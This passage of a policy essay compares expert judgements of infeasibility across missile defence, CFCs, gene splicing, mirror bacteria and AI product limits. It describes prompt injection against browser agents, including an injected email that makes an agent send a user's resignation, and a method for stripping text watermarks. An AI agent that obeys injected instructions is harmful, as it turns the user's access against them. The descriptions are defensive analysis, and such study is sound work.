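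In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the United States would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The satellites would cost about $720 billion over twenty years, because each lasts only five years and would need replacing.

That comes to $72 billion for every missile in the salvo. The Pentagon expects its own new Sentinel missiles to cost about $160 million each, so the defence would cost about 450 times as much as the attack. The comparison is rough, because the satellites could also deal with ten missiles from another part of the world. But if Russia launched twenty from one area, the United States would need about twice as many satellites. The ratio could be worse against fast-burning solid-fuel missiles. Wilkins (2026),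 in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites the Physical Society's estimate of at least 1,600 interceptors per missile.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme and puts its cost at $185 billion, said that the CBO "is not estimating what I'm building". He may be right, because the government has published few details and a smaller system would cost less. But a smaller system would also stop fewer missiles, and the CBO found that even the $1.2 trillion version could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. In October, Frederick Lamb, who chaired the society's panel, and a colleague restated the physicists' view in Lamb and Grego (2026), *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

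The programme has continued regardless. In April 2026 the government awarded twelve companies $3.2 billion for work on space-based interceptors, and the Defense Department requested $17.9 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 budget. Most of that request depends on a special budget bill that the Senate can pass without the opposition's votes.

### What the missing theorem cost

Without a proof, the experts had to make their case again whenever the technology or the government changed. The cryptographers did so in 1997 and 2015, and the physicists in 1968, 1987 and 2025. Officials could meanwhile keep a power or programme in place in case someone solved the problem. But a proof might not have helped the experts much. The most rigorous part of the encryption argument, that a spare key works for anyone who holds it, did not stop Britain from ordering Apple to provide access. And if someone had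 proved that no missile shield could be perfect, supporters could have said they would accept an imperfect one, as the Pentagon did in 1987.

The experts' judgements delayed governments where a rule required evidence that the technology worked. Ofcom cannot order a company to use an unaccredited scanner, and Nitze's test gave Congress a standard for any deployment. But a later government can ignore such rules or decide that the technology is good enough, as Bush did after Clinton had postponed deployment.

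Expert judgements that a policy was unworkable narrowed it when supporters had a less ambitious option and opponents had enough votes to force them to take it. European governments narrowed their plans to unencrypted messages, and Nixon narrowed his to defending missile silos. The experts usually needed allies with other motives to change policy, including software exporters, civil liberties groups and suburban residents.

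Objectors also had more leverage when a government needed their cooperation. WhatsApp and Signal could threaten to leave Britain because ministers wanted to regulate services those companies ran. The physicists who boycotted SDI had much less leverage because other scientists took the money. A researcher who judged that advanced AI could not be controlled would be in the physicists' position if governments and companies could hire others instead.

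## Companies and scientists who held back because of danger

The physicists who refused SDI money thought a shield over the whole population would not work. Companies and scientists have also held back from things that did work, or that they expected to work, because experts judged them dangerous. People who argue for restraint usually cite these cases. The best known, none of which involved an impossibility theorem, concern the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the first gene-splicing experiments, and mirror bacteria, which nobody has built yet.

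### DuPont's promise

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. They are also extremely stable. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock calculated that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis in *Nature* about what would happen to the gases:

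1. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them.
2. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving a molecule of ordinary oxygen, which has two.
3. A loose oxygen atom then pulls the stolen one away from the chlorine, and the pair forms ordinary oxygen as well.
4. The chlorine atom is now free to attack another ozone molecule.

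One chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer.

The American chemical company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, made a conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop or slow down if a named finding or event occurs. In a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, reproduces the wording. The company seems to have made the promise more than once. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (Los Angeles Times) dates it to 1974, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes a version that refers to "credible research" and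 "a significant threat". None of this wording specified how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, so in practice DuPont would decide.

DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. It warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

The companies that sold aerosol sprays were the first to give up CFCs. Johnson Wax announced in June 1975 that it would stop using them, and other consumer brands followed. Almost every American aerosol company had already switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978 (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). These companies had good commercial reasons to switch, since campaigners were calling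 for boycotts and the replacement propellants were much cheaper. DuPont, by contrast, stood to lose up to a quarter of its CFC business.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses, and DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance to oppose them. The pressure soon eased. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent; scientists had previously expected 10 to 15. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

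### From the ozone hole to the phase-out

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was causing it. But the idea of a hole in the sky frightened people in a way that a gradual decline had not.

The following summer, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Nearly every scenario they tested led to a significant loss of ozone. That September, DuPont maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but it now supported a worldwide limit because nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. It added that companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years with the necessary incentives.

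On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production over about ten years. It came into force in January 1989.

In early 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the company stood by the promise, but that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

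On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings. More than 100 scientists had helped it reanalyse nearly all the existing measurements. The panel found that average ozone levels over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986. The winter losses reached 6.2 per cent in places and were larger than the models had predicted. The panel wrote that CFCs and other gases might account for all or part of the decline. It was more confident about Antarctica, where "the weight of evidence strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible.

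On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs. By its own analysis, the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if every country obeyed the Montreal Protocol. The company did not give a date at first. In June 1990 governments agreed in London to end production by 2000. The following year DuPont brought its own deadline forward to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

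### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. McFarland had served on the panel, and he and Steed recommended the phase-out as soon as it issued its report. Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), also credits scientists with a leading role. He describes an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and officials who gave governments and manufacturers information and helped them form their policies.

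Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money. After the American aerosol market collapsed, manufacturers had too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only large companies could make them. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But few customers would buy it while they could still get cheap CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

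The company also expected regulation. By 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed thought strict American limits were inevitable unless the industry acted. Limits that applied only in America would have helped DuPont's European rivals, as the aerosol ban had, but a treaty would bind them too.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, objects to the purely scientific account of DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs. The panel had not conclusively proved the theory about CFCs, and its findings did not require a particular policy. DuPont could have defended the Montreal Protocol as a reasonable compromise, as most of the industries that used CFCs did. In Falkner's view, DuPont saw where the science was heading and decided to move first so that it could help design an orderly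 phase-out.

| | Evidence | Substitutes | Regulation | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | An untested hypothesis | Research under way | Several states and Congress consider aerosol bans | Promises to stop if the evidence shows harm, but opposes limits |
| 1982–83 | Scientists predict smaller losses | Several known, all too toxic or too expensive | Little prospect of new rules | Has stopped funding research on substitutes |
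| 1986 | An ozone hole with no agreed cause | Possible in about five years, with incentives | EPA officials call for steep cuts | Supports a worldwide limit |
| Late March 1988 | Measured losses in the north, and strong evidence about Antarctica | In development, with a treaty to create demand | Countries have agreed to halve production and may go further | Announces a complete phase-out |

The evidence grew stronger, the substitutes improved and the threat of regulation increased over the same period, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But the evidence changed between 4 and 24 March 1988, while the substitutes hardly did. The panel's findings best explain the timing of DuPont's decision, partly because the company knew they would lead to stricter rules. The findings would probably not have been enough if DuPont had had neither substitutes nor a treaty to restrain its competitors.

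DuPont's 1975 promise may have influenced its decision a little, since the senators could quote it to embarrass the company, though DuPont denied that their letter had any effect. The promise's main weakness was that the company could acknowledge it and still refuse to act, as Heckert did on 4 March.

DuPont was giving up CFC sales of about $600 million a year, and it committed over $75 million to research on substitutes in 1988 and 1989. It expected to earn this back, but it gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers found ways to clean circuit boards without DuPont's chemicals, and Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. The German company Hoechst, which stopped making CFCs in 1994, had less to lose because CFCs made up only about half a per cent of its turnover.

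American aerosol companies began to drop CFCs before the 1978 ban, but DuPont agreed to phase them out completely only after governments had signed a treaty to limit them. DuPont's commitment went further than the treaty and made it easier for governments to tighten the rules for everyone.

### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In the summer of 1971 she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed that the altered bacteria might endanger public health, and Mertz never carried out the experiment. Yi (2025) tells her story in *Asilomar,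 Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

Two years later John Morrow, another student of Berg's, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal DNA in bacteria. Other laboratories could soon have done the same with more dangerous genes. On 26 July 1974 *Science* published a letter in which Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting had considered the risks. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other gene-splicing work could continue.

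Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows, all of them complied. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) and *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* (National Library of Medicine) both say the pause was "universally observed". This is hard to verify because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but anyone who broke the pause could not have published the results without revealing that they had done so.

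The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers, officials and journalists, who made up more than a tenth of the participants. They had few data to consider. Some prominent members objected, but the meeting agreed to let the research resume under strict precautions, which would increase with the estimated risk. Scientists would do the more worrying experiments in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976, and other countries issued their own.

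Congress passed no law to restrict the research, but laboratories that wanted NIH grants had to follow the guidelines. That was enough while most of the work depended on public money. Some local politicians wanted stricter limits, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary ban on the riskier experiments.

The pause delayed most scientists' work by some months, and extra paperwork and equipment followed. Mertz lost more, because she had helped develop the methods and had given up her own cloning experiment, while the patents went to Cohen and Boyer. Stanford filed the first application in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) describes the threats of regulation and the public outcry that Berg faced.

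The pause probably held because it covered only a few kinds of experiment and the scientists who observed it knew that a meeting would soon reconsider it. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public grants, and their leaders knew one another, so a scientist who cheated would have risked money and reputation. Nobody had a product to sell either, since the first drug made with the technique, human insulin, did not reach patients until 1982. Once companies and universities were racing to make insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH guidelines.

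Berg believes the public trusted the scientists because they gave the warning despite having the most to gain from carrying on. They also wanted to settle the rules before somebody else did. He doubts that a similar meeting would work as well today on subjects where commercial interests or moral disagreements are already entrenched.

The danger turned out to be much smaller than many people had feared. Berg wrote that by 2004 scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The biologists of 1974 had acted on a suspicion of danger, which they could do because the pause was short. Scientists would be much less willing to give up a promising technique permanently on the same evidence.

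### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. A few biologists hoped to build one, partly out of curiosity and partly because it might produce mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly.

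In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned in *Science* that nobody should do this. The article had 38 authors in nine countries, according to JCVI's *Researchers call global discussion about possible risks mirror bacteria*, and some of them had spent years working towards mirror life themselves. They thought that someone could build a mirror bacterium within ten to thirty years. An accompanying technical report of about 300 pages set out the danger:

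1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Reversed molecules often wouldn't fit, so humans, other animals and perhaps plants could have trouble fighting an infection.
2. Viruses and amoebae keep ordinary bacteria in check. A virus has to use the machinery of the cell it infects, and an amoeba has to digest what it swallows, so most would be unable to feed on mirror bacteria.
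3. Mirror bacteria could not use many ordinary nutrients. But some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and bacteria can live on them.
4. Mirror bacteria that escaped could therefore spread like an invasive species. They would keep infecting animals and plants, which would carry them to new places.

Designers could try to contain the bacteria by making them depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory. This might prevent an accident, but two of the scientists behind the warning argue in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that it would not stop sabotage, because a person with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the safeguard. Nobody could then retrieve the bacteria from the environment.

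The case of mirror bacteria is the closest parallel to the claim that an advanced AI system cannot be contained once built. In both cases, the safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and one failure could be irreversible. Neither claim is a theorem. The biologists judged containment infeasible and forecast harm by extrapolating from experiments with mirror molecules and from what they know about natural bacteria. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, acknowledged that there was not yet enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be" (IFLScience, *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*).

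The scientists who had been trying to build mirror life gave up the goal. Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the article's first author, was in a group that won a National Science Foundation grant in 2019 to work towards a mirror cell. An article in Think Global Health reported that, in the first half of 2025, its authors knew of nobody who still intended to create mirror life. The scientists lost little by stopping, since they had no product to give up and could still make individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

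After scientists met again at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Statement on Superintelligence uses the same kind of default rule. The *Science* article had also asked funders to announce that they would not pay for attempts to create mirror bacteria.

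The US National Academies began an independent study, and the Institut Pasteur in Paris held the first international conference on mirror life in June 2025. The organisers also planned meetings in Manchester and Singapore, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). Also in 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. None of these steps is legally binding, and the scientists who issued the warning have said that self-restraint is not enough.

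Some scientists object to the proposal to forbid whole mirror organisms. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared it to banning the transistor because of worries about cybercrime thirty years later. The comparison is not quite fair, since the proposal would leave most of the useful chemistry alone. It applies better to restrictions on the steps that lead towards an organism.

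Scientists now disagree mainly about those steps. Ting Zhu, whose group at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of organisms that remain far out of reach should not halt mirror-image molecular biology. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in cells. It could make useful drugs far more cheaply than chemists can today, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to building a mirror bacterium.

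### What made restraint easier

| | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people agreed to | To halve production, and later to end it | To put off a few kinds of experiment, then to follow guidelines | Not to build the organism unless research shows that it is safe |
| Number of actors | Fewer than six major producers, but many users | A small number of laboratories | A few research groups |
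| Substitutes | More expensive chemicals, which the producers could sell at a profit | Safer versions of the same experiments | Individual mirror molecules made by chemists |
| Sunk investment | Factories, and billions of dollars' worth of customers' equipment | Grants and a few years of work | Grants and a few years of work |
| Visibility of violations | High, because scientists can measure the gases in the air | Moderate, because scientists want to publish | Moderate for open research, low for a secret project |
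| Time to first profit | None, since companies already sold them | About eight years | At least ten years, and perhaps never |

The biologists acted within months or years of recognising a possible danger, before anyone had built an industry. The chemical companies took nearly fourteen years from Molina and Rowland's paper to DuPont's announcement, and they needed substitutes to sell. Substitutes seem to matter most when a technology already earns money. People can stop without compensation if nobody has invested much yet.

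It also helped that scientists could detect cheating on CFCs from far away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Monitoring from a distance would not reveal a secret attempt to build a mirror bacterium until the organism had escaped, and by then it would be too late.

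These cases are famous because people held back, so they make restraint look more common than it is. Asbestos manufacturers carried on for decades after doctors had linked the dust to fatal disease, until lawsuits and legislation forced most of them to stop. They faced much stronger evidence of harm than the biologists at Asilomar did, but they also had mines, factories and customers to lose.

The agreement on mirror bacteria has not yet had a real test, because nobody can build one. The test will come if other scientists learn to make mirror ribosomes and to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. A laboratory might then be only a step or two away from making a mirror bacterium, and would have much more to gain by continuing than anyone had in 2024.

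## Known limits of present AI products and how firms and regulators responded

Unlike the biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria, AI companies already sell products that many experts agree have limits. No risk score can meet every common standard of fairness at once, hostile text can hijack an AI agent, capable attackers can remove the marks that identify AI-generated content, and language models make false statements. In each case, firms and regulators could give up the goal, drop a requirement, restrict the cases covered, or accept the remaining risk.

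### Risk scores that cannot be fair in every way

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, examined one such product, COMPAS, using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low risk nearly twice as often as Black ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of the people in each who received it reoffended.

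Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to conflict, using four quantities:

- The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. Northpointe's standard was that this should be equal across groups.
- The *false negative rate*, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who received a low-risk rating.
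- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of people who did not reoffend but received a high-risk rating. ProPublica wanted both error rates to be equal across groups.

A single equation connects them:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly rates *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each of these people, it wrongly rates (1 − PPV)/PPV others high risk. Multiplying the two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

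Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 400 | 200 |
| Everyone with a high-risk rating | 500 | 250 |
| False alarms | 100 | 50 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a person in group B who will not reoffend. The designer could instead equalise the error rates by letting group B's false positive rate rise to 20 per cent. But then only 57 per cent of people rated high-risk in group B would reoffend, compared with 80 per cent in group A, so a judge would have good reason to read the same rating differently for each group.

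In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If PPVs and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which raises the last term in the equation.

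Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who do not.

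Call these two averages *y* for reoffenders and *x* for everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who reoffend, so in a group with base rate *p*,

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which means that (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. So a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can approximately meet them only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

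The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without software, so a court that abandoned COMPAS would still face the trade-off. The theorem does not determine which standard to drop, and Chouldechova argues that this depends on how people use the score. In the example above, if judges gave 12 months to everyone rated high-risk and 6 months to everyone else, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 7.2 months in group A and 6.4 in group B. If a high-risk rating led to extra help instead, wrongly giving someone that rating would do less harm.

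Courts and lawmakers have mostly chosen a standard or required a warning. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider COMPAS scores as long as the score did not decide the sentence. Reports containing a score had to warn judges about its limits, including doubts about its treatment of minority defendants. The ruling came two months before Kleinberg and colleagues' paper, so the theorem cannot have prompted it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to audit automated hiring tools by comparing how often the tools select people from each group. That measure comes from American employment guidance of the 1970s, and an employer can report it without checking whether the tool's error rates are equal across groups.

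### Hostile text that an AI system takes for an instruction

A language model often has to read text from strangers, such as web pages and emails. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides an instruction in that text and the model follows it. A model that only writes summaries may produce a bad one, but if the model is an agent that can click, type and send messages on a user's behalf, the attacker may be able to use whatever the agent can access.

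On 8 December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning by David C, one of its technical directors. It compared prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form that should contain only data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thought it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

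Two weeks later OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes its defences for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. It compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both statements are infeasibility judgements about current technology. A different kind of model, with separate channels for instructions and data, might avoid the problem.

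OpenAI kept the agent available and worked to make it more secure. It trained another AI system to search for successful attacks, then trained the agent to resist them, and gave the improved version to all Atlas users. In one attack that the system found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The agent asks for confirmation before certain steps, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI also advised people to give the agent narrow tasks and to keep it logged out of their accounts when it doesn't need them. In February 2026, OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT for people at unusually high risk. This mode blocks many of the ways an attacker could extract data.

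OpenAI had thus accepted the remaining risk for most users and restricted the use cases for a few. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI's admission raised doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely on the open web.

Anthropic had been more cautious in August 2025, when it limited its own browser agent to 1,000 subscribers because attacks in its tests had succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. It also blocked the agent from some kinds of website, including financial services. It had opened the agent to all paying subscribers by the end of the year, so the known weakness delayed the general release by about four months.

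The main dispute is over how good a defence has to be. OpenAI wants people to trust the agent as they would trust a competent colleague who knows about security, but such a colleague can still fall for a scam. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a defence is good enough if it works 99 per cent of the time. He points out that correctly separating database commands from data stops SQL injection every time, and that nobody could safely run a database that was only 99 per cent protected. His standard makes sense because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

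David C suggests ordinary software controls that work even when the model has been fooled. For example, while an assistant is reading a stranger's email, it could lose any power the stranger would not have. This reliably limits the damage, but it also makes an agent much less useful, since people want an assistant that can read an email and then act on it. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

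### Marks that a capable attacker can remove

Several governments want people to be able to recognise AI-generated text, pictures and sound. One way to help them is to add a watermark, a statistical pattern that the developer's software can detect but people cannot notice. For example, a model might choose slightly more often from a secret list of words.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. An attacker with limited computing power cannot remove a strong watermark without seriously damaging the quality of the content. A weak one only has to survive certain specified changes, or none at all. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker has two things:

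1. a way to judge how well any piece of content answers the original request;
2. a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that can, over many steps, reach most of the other good answers.

The attacker makes a change to the text, keeps it if the quality has not fallen, and repeats. The text drifts through the set of good answers. Only a small part of that set can carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would flag many people who had written their own text. After enough steps, the attacker almost certainly has an unmarked answer of equal quality. Its meaning may have changed somewhat, but a student who wants a good essay doesn't need to keep the meaning of the first draft.

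Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks. Before the attack, the average strength of the signal was between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above the level expected in unmarked text. Afterwards it was below 1.645, the usual threshold for limiting the share of unmarked text wrongly flagged to 5 per cent. Another AI model used as a judge only slightly preferred the original texts.

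The assumptions are realistic for essays and news stories, but less so for requests with few good answers. If a request has only one right answer, an attacker can't change the output without making it wrong, but the developer couldn't have added a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as AI improves, because a model that can write good answers can usually judge them too. They still consider weak watermarks useful for identifying exact copies, keeping AI-generated text out of training data, and making cheating harder.

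Lawmakers have allowed for this limit in their rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The method must be effective and robust, but only as far as technically feasible. In December 2025 the European Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code on how to comply. The Commission asked developers to combine several methods, such as a hidden watermark and a signed record attached to the file, because no single method was enough.

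California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers images, video and audio from large providers, but not text. The hidden mark it requires must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A provider that licenses its model to another company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled the marking.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. Metadata is lost when someone copies only the text or takes a screenshot. The rules therefore also forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, and require online platforms to look for unlabelled AI content. Authorities can punish people who break the ban, but only if they can identify them.

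All three governments dropped the requirement that a mark survive a determined attacker. This is reasonable if the aim is to inform people about ordinary content, most of which nobody has tried to disguise. Such marks offer much less protection against a propagandist, who can remove them or use a model that never adds them.

Companies have responded differently to the weakness of text watermarks. Google puts a watermark in text from its Gemini models. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had held back a finished text watermark for about a year. OpenAI said that bad actors could easily get around it, for instance by having another model reword the text, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. The technical argument was sound, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to accept it. In a survey reported by the newspaper, nearly a third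 of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival did not.

### What has been proved about false statements

People who call it impossible to stop language models from making things up, or "hallucinating", usually have one of two proofs in mind.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the same kind of argument as Turing's halting proof. The proof lists every possible language model and every possible question. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

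The proof covers any model that a computer can run, whatever its design or training data. But the "truth" in it is a function that the prover built to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues argue that their result carries over to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. The result does show that no model can answer every question that has a computable answer, but not that a model must be wrong about chemistry or French history. They also count any departure from the single correct answer as a hallucination, including a reply of "I don't know".

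Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a more informative proof about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The proof uses an estimate that Turing devised. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 recorded sightings are of species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20 per cent. Likewise, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many more are missing. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, has to give some probability to these missing facts. But its training data doesn't show which of the possible statements are true, and each unknown birthday has 364 wrong dates. The model therefore makes false statements of this kind at a rate close to the share of facts that appear once in its training data.

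Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". For birthdays, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that are birthdays appearing only once, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples and an *s* of 20 per cent, the error rate must be at least 18 per cent minus δ. The proof assumes the training data contain no errors, but real data contain many, so the true rate may well be higher.

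A developer can avoid the bound by accepting a larger δ, meaning worse calibration. A model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" is never wrong, but it is badly calibrated as a model of human writing. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate text but have not yet been trained further to become products.

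*Innovation* (2026) shows that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that innovates, meaning roughly that it produces statements that go beyond its training data, will very probably also hallucinate. Enough training data might still remove the problem. Together, the results suggest that a developer can eliminate false statements by making a model say less, which customers may not want.

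### How developers and privacy regulators responded

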